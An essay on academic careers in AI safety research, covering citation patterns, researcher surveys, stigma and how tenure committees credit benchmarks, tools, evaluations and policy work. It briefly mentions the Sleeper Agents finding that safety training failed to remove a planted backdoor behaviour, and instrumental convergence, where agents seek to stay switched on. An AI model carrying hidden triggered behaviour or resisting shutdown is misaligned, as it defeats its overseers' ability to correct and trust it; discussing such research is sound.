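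Part of the worldwide gap comes from where safety researchers work. American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, and American articles attract many citations whatever their subject. Indian authors, whose AI articles average 11.4 citations, contributed to 4% of safety articles and 10% of AI articles. Safety articles would therefore average more citations than AI articles even if each country's safety articles were cited only as often as its other work.

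The tables allow a rough correction for differences between countries. Across the nine countries together, safety articles average 38.0 citations and AI articles 24.0, a ratio of about 1.6. If each country's safety articles had been cited as often, on average, as its AI articles, the safety average would have been 27.4. The corrected ratio is therefore 38.0 to 27.4, or about 1.4. (Articles whose authors work in several of these countries are counted more than once.) For an American department comparing its candidates with one another, about 40% is a better estimate of the average advantage.

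### A few famous papers

ETO also publishes figures for the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. This group includes 1,643 of the 11,829 American safety articles (14%). These average 235 citations each and received 68% of all citations to American safety articles. The others average about 18.

A single paper can noticeably affect these averages. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) mentions an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations on training language models to follow instructions. If ETO's classifier counted that paper as safety, it would raise the average for American safety articles by about one citation.

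Citations are spread just as unevenly across AI research as a whole, however, so famous papers do not explain safety's higher average. Without the top-cited group, American AI articles average about 10.5 citations, and the ratio rises to 1.7. This comparison somewhat favours safety, because it leaves out 16% of the American AI articles but only 14% of the safety ones. It still suggests that the advantage extends to less prominent papers.

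A median would describe a typical paper better, since half of all papers fall below it. ETO publishes only averages, but someone could calculate medians using the safety labels it offers for OpenAlex, a free database of publications. The nearest substitute is *Whose fairness?* (2026), in which Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, which is part of safety in the broad sense. The papers averaged 93.5 citations, but the median was 9, and only 6 for papers on bias in language models. General AI conferences can have a similar gap on a smaller scale. Papers at a Brazilian one averaged 6.5 citations with a median of 2, according to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026).

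### Young papers in a growing field

Safety articles are younger than other AI articles on average, because the field has grown faster. The number of American safety articles rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for AI. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, and ETO's averages count citations no matter how long after publication they appear. A comparison of papers of the same age might therefore show a larger advantage for safety. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which compares companies, deals with this problem by counting only the citations a paper receives in its year of publication and the next three years.

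Growth in the field also raises citations to earlier papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 2,182 papers on safety in the narrow sense at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including 1,282 in 2025 alone. If each 2025 paper cited ten of the 900 earlier ones, the earlier papers would gain 14 citations each on average that year. If the field had published the same number of papers every year, and each 2025 paper still cited ten earlier ones, the average would have been only two.

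Someone who published on safety in 2021 may have a high citation count partly because so many people entered the field afterward. A new assistant professor's papers will benefit in the same way only if the field keeps growing quickly. By the tenure review, some of that person's best work may be only a year old and have few citations, so a committee that looks only at totals will give it little weight.

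### Company co-authors

AI papers from companies receive far more citations than those from universities. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI research at five companies and six American universities from 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies averaged 78 citations and the universities 22. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar pattern for funding. At ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers.

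*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that papers with company authors received more citations even after allowing for topic, so a preference for popular topics doesn't fully explain the difference. Companies may also have more computing power, better publicity or stronger researchers. Academics who can work with a company do gain an advantage, but this is little guide to how a department's other safety researchers will do.

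Company papers do not seem to explain safety's higher average, though. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have 1,331 safety articles in ETO's table. Subtracting these from the American safety total, and the companies' AI articles from the American AI total, lowers the averages to about 41 citations per safety article and 29 per AI article, and the ratio is still 1.4. This calculation treats all of the companies' articles as American and does not adjust for papers that two of the companies wrote together. Meta's safety articles average fewer citations than its AI articles as a whole, 70.5 against 112.2.

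An author's reputation may affect citations more than the paper's topic does. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), Chu, Shen and colleagues studied 31 papers that introduced tests of language model safety. Papers with and without company authors did not differ significantly in citations. But citations rose with the h-index of the paper's most prominent author, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Famous researchers may attract more attention or write better papers, and the study could not separate these explanations. Either way, a junior researcher without a famous co-author will probably get fewer citations than the averages suggest.

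After all these adjustments, safety research in the broad sense probably still has some citation advantage, perhaps partly because explainability and robustness are useful throughout machine learning. Nobody seems to have published a comparable average for safety in the narrow sense. For an assistant professor who works on safety in that sense, with recent papers and no company co-authors, a typical paper probably has around ten citations, not 28 or 48. A colleague elsewhere in machine learning is unlikely to have a very different record.

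### Should departments judge people by citations?

Citations track reputation when many people's records are added together. *Faculty citation measures are highly correlated with peer assessment* (2017) found correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 between the citations of American computer science faculty and their departments' reputation scores in the U.S. News rankings. Citations are easy to collect, and they give a candidate some protection against a referee who dislikes the subject. A safety researcher in a sceptical department could point to hundreds of citations as evidence that other people find the work useful.

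Citation counts are much less reliable for one person than for a department. Lucky and unlucky papers balance out in a department's total, but an assistant professor with 15 papers may get most of their citations from one on which they were the eighth author. The count doesn't show whether later authors built on a paper, criticised it or mentioned it in a list. It also misses most uses outside research. A safety researcher's report might have very few citations even if a government adopted a testing procedure from it.

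People can also fake citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist, used a language model to write 20 articles under that name, and created a Google Scholar profile. They then bought 50 citations from a company. Few candidates are likely to do this, but a committee that relied on the profile alone would not have noticed the fraud.

Journal-based measures have a further problem, because they rate a paper by how often other papers in the same journal are cited. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its articles from the previous two years receive. In *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists*, Jinzhong Yang notes that it was originally a tool for librarians choosing which journals to buy, but defends its use in promotion because it is easy to understand and correlates with journals' quality and reputation. But citations are so uneven that most articles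 in a journal fall below its average, so a high impact factor is weak evidence about any one of them.

Some departments use the measure in formulas. An environmental institute at Loyola University Chicago multiplied a journal's impact factor by the article's own citations, according to documents that McKiernan and colleagues compiled. An article with 10 citations in a journal with an impact factor of 10 would score 100, the same as one with 50 citations in a journal with an impact factor of 2. A NeurIPS paper would have no score, because NeurIPS is not a journal.

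### The Declaration and the European coalition

A group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) at a cell biology meeting in 2012 and published it the next year. It recommends that institutions not use journal-based measures such as the impact factor as a substitute for judging individual papers, or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. It also recommends that they state their criteria openly and consider outputs such as datasets and software. DORA allows some citation counts, and it recommends article-level measures over journal-level ones.

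The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), founded in 2022 by European universities, funders and other organisations, goes further. Its members agree to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, relying chiefly on peer review and using numbers only to support it. They also promise to stop using the impact factor and h-index inappropriately, and to keep rankings of institutions out of the assessment of researchers. Members have five years from signing to complete at least one round of revisions to their criteria, so the first members have until the end of 2027.

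CoARA's promises are more relevant to computer scientists than DORA's main demand, which concerns journal impact factors. A department that judges people by their conference papers can comply with the letter of that demand without changing anything, even if it counts NeurIPS papers much as a biology department counts papers in *Nature*. But most of CoARA's members are in Europe, so its agreement does not bind the American departments where many safety researchers seek tenure.

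Signing DORA is voluntary, and there is little evidence on what committees did afterwards. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review* (McKiernan et al., 2019), the best study of written rules, examined review, promotion and tenure documents from a representative sample of American and Canadian universities. The impact factor or a close equivalent appeared in documents from 40% of the research-intensive universities and 18% of those that mainly offer master's degrees. Of the institutions that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, 13% urged caution, and none prohibited it. Several of the documents supporting its use date from 2014 or later, after DORA's publication.

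These figures cover all disciplines, and because they describe a single period, they don't show whether use of the impact factor was rising or falling. They may also understate how much committees rely on it, since members can look it up even if the rules don't mention it. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues is more recent and covers people's own behaviour, but it concerns the use of citations generally, which DORA allows. Neither study compares the same departments before and after they signed a declaration such as DORA.

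Utrecht University in the Netherlands announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion and give more weight to teamwork and open science. More than 150 Dutch academics signed a letter objecting that without such measures, assessments would become more arbitrary and candidates harder to compare. Their worry applies to safety researchers too, because a committee that sets aside metrics has to rely more on its own reading of a candidate's work and on reference letters.

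## What do other computer scientists think of safety research?

Most AI researchers think society should do more safety research, and few call it a waste of time. But a professor who believes AI is dangerous can still consider the research on that danger weak and prefer to hire someone in another field, such as databases. Surveys have measured opinions about the danger fairly well, but there is little good data on opinions about the research. No survey seems to have covered whether computer scientists would want a safety researcher in their own department.

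### How worried are AI researchers?

The best-known survey figures come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, which they reported as a 15% response rate. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

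Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered criticisms in a 2025 FAQ on its methods. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so the result probably wasn't caused by alarmed researchers responding more often. This doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because someone asked for the probability of extinction may give a number even if the possibility had never worried them.

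An open question avoids this problem. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers who had written AI preprints what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They emailed 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed make up 4.3% of the people emailed. Only 3.4% of the answers to this question named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, while malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%.

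One member of the team titled her account of this finding *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion goes further than the survey question allows, since a person whose main worry is misinformation may also worry about extinction. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Combining existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears would create the largest group, with as much as 12%. Many researchers seem to think that catastrophe is possible, even if it isn't their main concern.

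Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. That year, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys' questions are too different to measure a trend, but such a shift would not be surprising after three years of rapid progress.

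### What do they think of the research?

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,329 of their respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70% wanted it prioritised more than at present. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 68% of 524 machine learning authors surveyed in 2019 wanted the same, compared with just under half in a 2016 survey that defined safety differently. In Grace's surveys the share rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT's release doesn't explain most of the increase since 2016.

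This is weaker support than it looks. The question defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, including policy research and work on making algorithms easier to interpret, so someone could answer "more" while thinking only of explainability. The question was also about society's priorities, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing that society should spend more on something.

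Responses to a narrower question were more mixed. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. Most (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. An important problem can look like a poor choice to an assistant professor who needs results within six years if it is hard and there is no obvious way to start on it.

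Severin Field came closer to asking about the research itself in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than a dozen were safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

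| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
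| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Academics and safety researchers disagree sharply on whether people overstate the risks, but barely on whether safety work wastes time. That is encouraging for candidates, but the last statement combines two complaints, that safety work wastes time and that it slows progress. A safety researcher might agree that it slows progress and welcome that. The sample is also small, and people who dislike the subject may have ignored the email.

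Members of AAAI, the field's main scientific society, seem at least as friendly to safety research. AAAI (2025) surveyed them for a report on the future of AI research, and 67.5% of those who answered the section on ethics and safety called the subject relevant or very relevant to their own work. Of the 475 survey respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation. But respondents could choose which sections to answer, and the published percentages are consistent with about 160 people answering this one. Even if everyone else considered the subject irrelevant, about 23% of the full sample would still consider it relevant to their work. Because the section covered ethics as well as safety, some of these people probably work on fairness or privacy.

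### Would they hire a safety researcher?

Several other recent surveys went to specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 272 experts on which risks deserve priority. In *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) covers the methods of 93 people who describe their work as AI safety or ethics. Such surveys can help someone choose a topic, but most of the people who vote in a department do not specialize in safety.

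Respondents to these questions also didn't have to choose between safety and other fields, as a hiring committee does. A department with one post to fill has to weigh safety against robotics, security or a subject it lacks staff to teach. Professors who want more safety research may think a company or another university should do it. A better survey would show professors pairs of CVs that differ only in research area and ask which candidate they would interview.

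A few opponents can matter more than the average opinion. In a department of 30 professors with the same views as Field's respondents, about five would agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. They might still vote for a strong candidate. But negative votes averaged only 8% in the promotion cases described earlier, or two or three votes in a department of that size, so five would stand out to the college committee.

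### Criticisms of the field, and replies

Academics most often complain that the field is speculative. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology policy, argue that AI safety has put existential and long-term risks ahead of harms that are already happening and fall unequally. Some of Field's respondents objected to the reasoning. One complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

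Russell and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, reply in the chapter they led for AAAI that recent advances have made some of this speculation concrete. They add that researchers now have to align working systems and that current methods are brittle. This reply is strongest for experiments. In *Sleeper Agents*, a reviewer could see that safety training had failed to remove a behaviour from an actual model. A sceptic can still ask whether the behaviour would arise on its own, since the researchers put it there themselves, but more experiments could help settle that question. Arguments about how a future superintelligence would behave are still open to the complaint that they are speculative.

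Field borrows a distinction from Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that helps explain why some colleagues like safety research and others don't. People who take an engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take a philosophical approach think about very advanced systems in the limit and will consider thought experiments that no current system could carry out. Computer science departments mostly hire and train people who take the engineering approach. In interviews that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI researchers in 2022, the researchers likewise preferred technical material about AI risk, written by people in machine learning, to philosophical material.

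Loose concepts are a related problem. Researchers disagree about what "AGI" means, and words such as "deception" and "goal" can imply more about a model than the evidence supports. In experimental papers, researchers can deal with this by stating exactly what they measured, though readers may doubt that the measurement captures the concept. Theorems in agent foundations are precise, but they describe idealised agents, and it can be unclear what they imply for a language model. The criticism about loose concepts applies most fully to informal essays, which have neither measurements nor proofs.

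Another complaint is that the field avoids peer review by publishing on forums and company websites. Safety researchers can reply that forum posts get quick and often detailed criticism, and that machine learning as a whole relies on preprints. The growth of safety research at the main conferences has also weakened the complaint for experimental work, but it still has some force for theory. Silva found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers may hardly have changed, since there were very few safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% of the 1,282 in 2025 is about eight. The share may have fallen mainly because the rest of the field grew.

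Closeness to companies is mainly a problem for experimental work, which often needs a company's models, computing power or money. A mathematician working on agent foundations needs none of these. Most researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities, a complaint about far more than safety research. A more specific accusation is that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and distract people from present harms. Conitzer and Russell doubt that companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity, but they concede that people may not respond effectively if they come to see that outcome as inevitable. A company's motives for publicising a risk are also poor evidence about whether the risk is real.

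Critics also associate the field with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors paid for much early safety research. They worry that a small network funds, publishes and praises its own members. Grace, who has faced a version of this charge, replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. That may not reassure critics who think the easy money is the problem. Recent papers are better evidence against the charge, since most of the 2026 conference papers on safety had no visible tie to specialist safety organisations or funders. A committee can check a particular candidate's ties by looking at their co-authors, funders and letter writers.

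Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among the academics, 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight, and 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who think a field is worthless don't read it. Respondents' views barely changed after Field gave them short passages about AI, even passages arguing that AI was dangerous. A candidate probably shouldn't count on winning over a sceptic with a good explanation in a job talk.

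The safety researchers in the sample were, in turn, somewhat less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields. The sample included too few safety researchers to support a firm conclusion, but a hiring committee would look for this weakness, and a candidate can fix it.

### Accounts of stigma

Nearly all the evidence that academics have looked down on safety research, or have stopped doing so, is testimony. The fullest account is by Conitzer and Russell, who both work on AI safety and wrote it for AAAI in March 2025. They trace the discomfort with safety research to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists viewed AI with suspicion, and many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about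 the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Conitzer and Russell say that people who worried about immediate harms later found somewhat more support among academics than people who worried about losing control of AI.

Conitzer and Russell date the change to recent years. A good number of leading academics broke with the norm by signing public statements such as the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They also recall that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain-English instructions about which answers to prefer. By 2025 this was an established technique. That February, a new association for safe and ethical AI drew 700 people to its first conference.

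Public support did not remove the awkwardness at once. Many prominent AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023. According to its preamble, it can be hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The centre campaigns on these risks, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but people would have had less need for a joint statement if they had felt comfortable speaking alone. In 2025 Field described an online debate that was becoming tribal, with "doomer" as one of the insults.

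These accounts are about what researchers felt able to say in public. None describes a hiring meeting or a tenure vote, where candidates would find stigma hardest to detect.

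## Do benchmarks, software, evaluations and policy work count towards tenure?

Benchmarks, software, evaluations and policy work can all count towards tenure in computer science, but a peer-reviewed paper about a benchmark or tool counts more reliably than the benchmark or tool itself. In the United States, policy work usually counts least, and departments tend to treat it as service. This matters for safety researchers because much of their work consists of test suites, tools, evaluations of released models, testimony and technical standards. Professional bodies have asked departments to give such work more credit, but there is little evidence on whether tenure committees do.

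### The 2025 guidance

In September 2025 the Computing Research Association published guidance on hiring and promotion that covers most of these outputs. A working group of eleven people wrote it, ten from universities and one from Microsoft. Earlier versions dealt mainly with research universities, while this one also covers teaching colleges and laboratories in industry and government.

The group found that computer scientists now publish so much that a candidate's peers may be unable to read the whole record critically. Committees may then count papers instead, which the group thinks may have contributed to plagiarism, predatory journals and reviewers who collude to accept each other's work. The group wants committees to judge the importance of a candidate's work, as the association's 2015 memo also recommended.

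Under the guidance, research has to add new knowledge in at least one of four ways. An engineering contribution makes a computer system do something that was impossible before. An empirical one establishes a fact by observation or experiment, a methodological one improves how people do research, and a theoretical one offers a new framework, model or theory. A safety benchmark could qualify as empirical research if it showed a previously unknown way that models fail, or as methodological research if it gave others a better way to test models.

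The group also discusses "artifacts", such as software and databases, that researchers build and other people use. Researchers don't yet routinely cite artifacts, so the group suggests looking at downloads, numbers of users, ratings on open-source sites, patents and licences. But it doubts that any number can capture an artifact's impact, and prefers the opinion of academic experts. It also warns that a popular program may involve no significant intellectual contribution. This could be true of a tool that puts ten existing safety tests behind one convenient interface, even if it has thousands of users.

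Creating an artifact can count as research, but the guidance lists managing code and data repositories under service, along with advising governments and helping to write technical standards. The group wants departments to recognise this work, but service usually counts least towards tenure. However, in a shorter companion document for deans and provosts, which the same eleven people wrote in July 2025, the Computing Research Association lists open-source software, datasets, benchmarks and even law briefs among the high-impact ways of sharing research. A candidate could therefore cite the July document to argue that a policy brief is research, though a sceptical colleague could reply that it is service under the September guidance.

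The September guidance also recommends sending letter writers a candidate's artifacts along with a few papers, and accepting some letters from researchers in industry and government laboratories. Both changes would help safety researchers, since the people who know a testing tool best may work at an AI company or a government institute. But the guidance only records what experienced computer scientists think departments should do, and contains no data on how committees treat artifacts.

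### What departments' own criteria say

Departments' written criteria vary considerably. The University of Oregon's *Review, Promotion and Tenure Procedures and Guidelines* (2017) weights research at 50%, teaching at 40% and service at 10% for untenured computer scientists. Candidates need a strong publication record in leading journals, conferences and workshops. Software and other forms of dissemination "will be recognized, if they are widely cited as having made an important contribution". People seldom cite the software they use, so even a tool with 10,000 users could fail to meet this standard.

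The University of South Carolina's *Tenure and Promotion Criteria and Procedures* (2019) are stricter. They require computer scientists to show "original research or scholarship in recognized, peer-reviewed publications", and the required criteria for research do not mention software or datasets. A benchmark would count if a conference had accepted a paper about it, but a tool without a paper probably wouldn't. Service is "of secondary importance in the overall performance of junior faculty", although candidates must be rated at least "good" in it.

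The computer science department at American University (2023) is more open to work other than publications. Its criteria describe publication as one indicator of achievement and add that "artifacts such as software, games, computer-based artwork, or computer chips, also transmit ideas". When hiring assistant professors, Ohio State University (2021) asks for "a record of high-quality research in the computing field" without specifying what form the research must take, so a search committee there could give full credit for a benchmark or tool.

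Some departments do use advice from the Computing Research Association. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* recognise that scholarly artifacts vary between areas of computer science, and the department sends an article by the association to the college's tenure committee with each dossier. Whitman College's *Computer Science Scholarship Guidelines* (2016) also quote the association. But both are small liberal arts colleges, and most safety researchers who want doctoral students will apply elsewhere. The criteria at Oregon, South Carolina and American predate the 2025 guidance, so they can't show whether it has had any effect.

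### How committees apply the criteria

Changing the written rules seems to make only a modest difference. *Innovation, entrepreneurship, promotion, and tenure* (Carter, Mundorff and colleagues, 2021) describes a coalition of more than 65 universities that wanted to give professors credit for patents, start-ups and similar work. Where campuses changed only their written guidelines, the effect was limited. In an exploratory survey, faculty said they struggled to evaluate such work and had usually received no training in doing so. The coalition expects real change to take at least five to ten years.

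The coalition campaigns for reform and gives no figures for how cases turned out. Start-ups also differ from safety benchmarks, but a committee faces much the same difficulty with both, because no journal or conference has already judged the work. *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* (Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the result for data and software depends as much on committee members' background and skill in those areas as on the guidelines. A candidate who has built a testing tool will probably do better if someone on the committee has maintained software.

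Better evidence exists, but it is confidential. At South Carolina, every professor who votes on a case must justify the vote in writing, based on the department's criteria. A researcher with access to justifications like these could see how often voters mention software or policy work, and whether they count it for or against the candidate.

### Datasets and benchmarks

Benchmarks have the clearest route to academic credit because NeurIPS has had a Datasets and Benchmarks Track since 2021. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a scoring method, for comparing models. According to *Position* (2025), which proposes a similar track for critiques of published papers, the track's organisers said in 2021 that there were "not enough incentives at NeurIPS to work and publish on data and benchmarks".

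NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that the Datasets and Benchmarks track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of submissions, compared with 25.8% for the main track. Papers from both tracks appear in the same proceedings.

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track and widened its scope. The track now invites papers that study evaluation itself, including red-teaming methods, audits, and analyses of why existing benchmarks fail (NeurIPS, 2026). A submission does not have to introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. This suits safety research, where important findings often show that a reassuring test doesn't measure what people thought it did.

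In its call for papers, NeurIPS promises reviewing as stringent as the main track's, with some additional rules. Reviewing is now double-blind by default, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Anyone who introduces a dataset must give reviewers access to it and describe it in a standard machine-readable format. Authors whose main contribution is a benchmark suite or tool must also submit working code.

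Nobody seems to have surveyed departments on whether they treat the track as equal to the main one. Oregon's criteria use acceptance rates as an indicator of a publication's significance, and the two tracks' rates were almost identical in 2024. But equal acceptance rates do not prove equal standards, because one track may attract stronger submissions. A dataset is seldom "technically incorrect", so scores in the track tend to be higher and closer together. Its chairs found it harder to separate good papers from ordinary ones by score, and asked senior reviewers to rank papers as well.

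Some machine learning professors probably consider a benchmark paper less of an achievement than a new method. Even within the benchmark track at NeurIPS, some of the 851 authors who answered a survey by the conference complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. Professors from other fields are less likely to make this distinction, since they will see a NeurIPS paper on the CV and may not know that the conference has tracks.

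The track's wider scope makes its standing more important. The organisers expect it to attract some work that used to go to the main track, and authors can't submit to both or switch later. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of "Fairness Through Awareness", a well-known theoretical paper from 2011 that would now belong in the evaluations track because it mainly defines a new measure of fairness. An assistant professor whose paper fits either track has to guess how colleagues will regard the choice several years later.

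A successful benchmark can bring in far more citations than an ordinary paper, because everyone who uses it has a reason to cite it. Most benchmarks don't get that many. *LAND* (2026) examined datasets in neuromorphic computing, which designs hardware and algorithms modelled on the brain, and found that citations went mostly to a small subset of them. The typical dataset paper cited only one other dataset from the field. Citations may be spread more evenly in AI safety, but researchers there also benefit from using the same test as everyone else. Building a benchmark is therefore risky for someone on probation, and starting early is safer because people need a few years to adopt it before the tenure review.

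### Software

Usage figures for a tool are easy to misread. Automated systems often download a package every time they test a program that depends on it, so 40,000 downloads might come from a few hundred people. A short list of named users is usually more convincing, and a letter writer can check it. The list might include two AI companies that run the tool before releasing a model, or 30 published papers that relied on it.

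The committee also needs to know what was new about the tool. A candidate might explain that earlier programs could test only single answers, and that this one was the first to test an AI agent over hundreds of steps. Under the 2025 guidance, that would be an engineering contribution. If the candidate mentions only the number of users, colleagues may conclude that the tool is a useful product but not research.

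Maintenance is harder to get credit for because it leaves little to show. For example, the maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular library for studying what happens inside language models, have to write new code when developers release models with a different design, fix bugs and answer questions. Other people's research depends on this work, but none of it produces a paper.

Oregon gives service a weight of 10% in its assessment, and this also has to cover committees and reviewing. If an assistant professor spends one day a week maintaining a tool and colleagues treat this as service, a fifth of the working week counts only towards that 10%. Oregon allows that some academic service may count as scholarship, depending on its nature and scope, but the candidate would have to argue for this.

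The simplest remedy is to publish a paper about the tool, which gives users something to cite. The NeurIPS evaluations track accepts papers on testing tools, and its reviewers consider whether a tool is well engineered, fills a real gap and could be widely adopted. For most such papers, the reviewing instructions include the rule "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided". The *Journal of Open Source Software* also publishes short papers on research software after reviewers have checked the code, although a committee in machine learning may not give them much weight. Neither option fully solves the maintenance problem, because years of bug fixes rarely justify a second paper.

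### Evaluations of released models

An evaluation of a particular model is harder to present as scholarship than a benchmark, even if it was more useful at the time. An academic might spend three months testing whether a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks, and the developer might delay the release because of the result. If the academic signed a confidentiality agreement, the only public record of the work may be a paragraph in a company report.

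Confidential reports cause trouble at tenure because the 2025 guidance expects letter writers to have access to all of a candidate's scholarly work. A letter from someone at the company or a government institute who has read the report could help, and the guidance supports such letters. South Carolina also accepts them, but only in addition to five from academics.

The NeurIPS track lets authors keep part of a test set private, so that developers cannot train models on the answers, as long as the public part is the paper's main contribution. Authors can restrict access to sensitive data only if this serves the public good and they use an established procedure that is quick, lasting and open to a large section of the public. This works for medical records, which researchers can see after some training, but works badly for questions about making a pathogen, which authors would want very few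 people to see.

Authors can sometimes avoid the problem by publishing the method without the data. The rules on hosting data apply only to papers that introduce a dataset, and a paper that is mainly analysis can omit its code if it gives reviewers enough detail to judge the claims. A researcher who has tested a company's model in confidence could write a general paper on how to design such a test, if the agreement allows it.

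Evaluations also go out of date quickly. For the 2026 track, authors had to submit by 6 May and got decisions on 24 September, for a conference in December. By then, a model that was new at the deadline was at least seven months old and might have had a successor. The tests may not last either. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) studied citations in research on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It found that 62% of the citations were to papers less than two years old, compared with 47% in research on evaluation metrics, and concluded that new results quickly make benchmarks irrelevant.

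At that pace, an evaluation from the first year of a professor's probation may seem outdated by the sixth. The method, or a general finding that also holds for later models, is most likely to last. A dossier entry such as "showed that safety tests in English miss failures in other languages" may still interest a letter writer, but "tested four leading models in 2022" will seem dated.

Large evaluations often have many authors as well, since they need engineers, subject experts and testers. The Computing Research Association's July document points out that authorship conventions differ. Many areas of computing list authors by contribution, theorists list them alphabetically, and some areas put the senior author last. A chemist on the college committee can't be expected to know what being seventh of 25 authors means. The September guidance suggests contribution statements for team research,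 and a sentence such as "I designed the scoring method and led the statistical analysis" clears up most of the confusion.

### Testimony, standards and policy briefs

American departments usually count policy work as service. University leaders discussed the consequences at a meeting at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in November 2025. *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement* (Palissery, 2026) reports that universities often praise work with the public in their mission statements but undervalue it when they assess academics. It also notes that work on standards and databases often falls outside peer review, and that some participants questioned whether peer review is the best way to judge scholarship.

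Departments have a reasonable case for treating much policy work as service. An expert who testifies to a legislature mostly explains what other people have found, and a legislator may have invited the expert because of a convenient opinion. But some policy work requires original research. For example, someone writing a standard for testing AI systems may have to work out how many tests it takes to detect a rare failure, which nobody may have done before.

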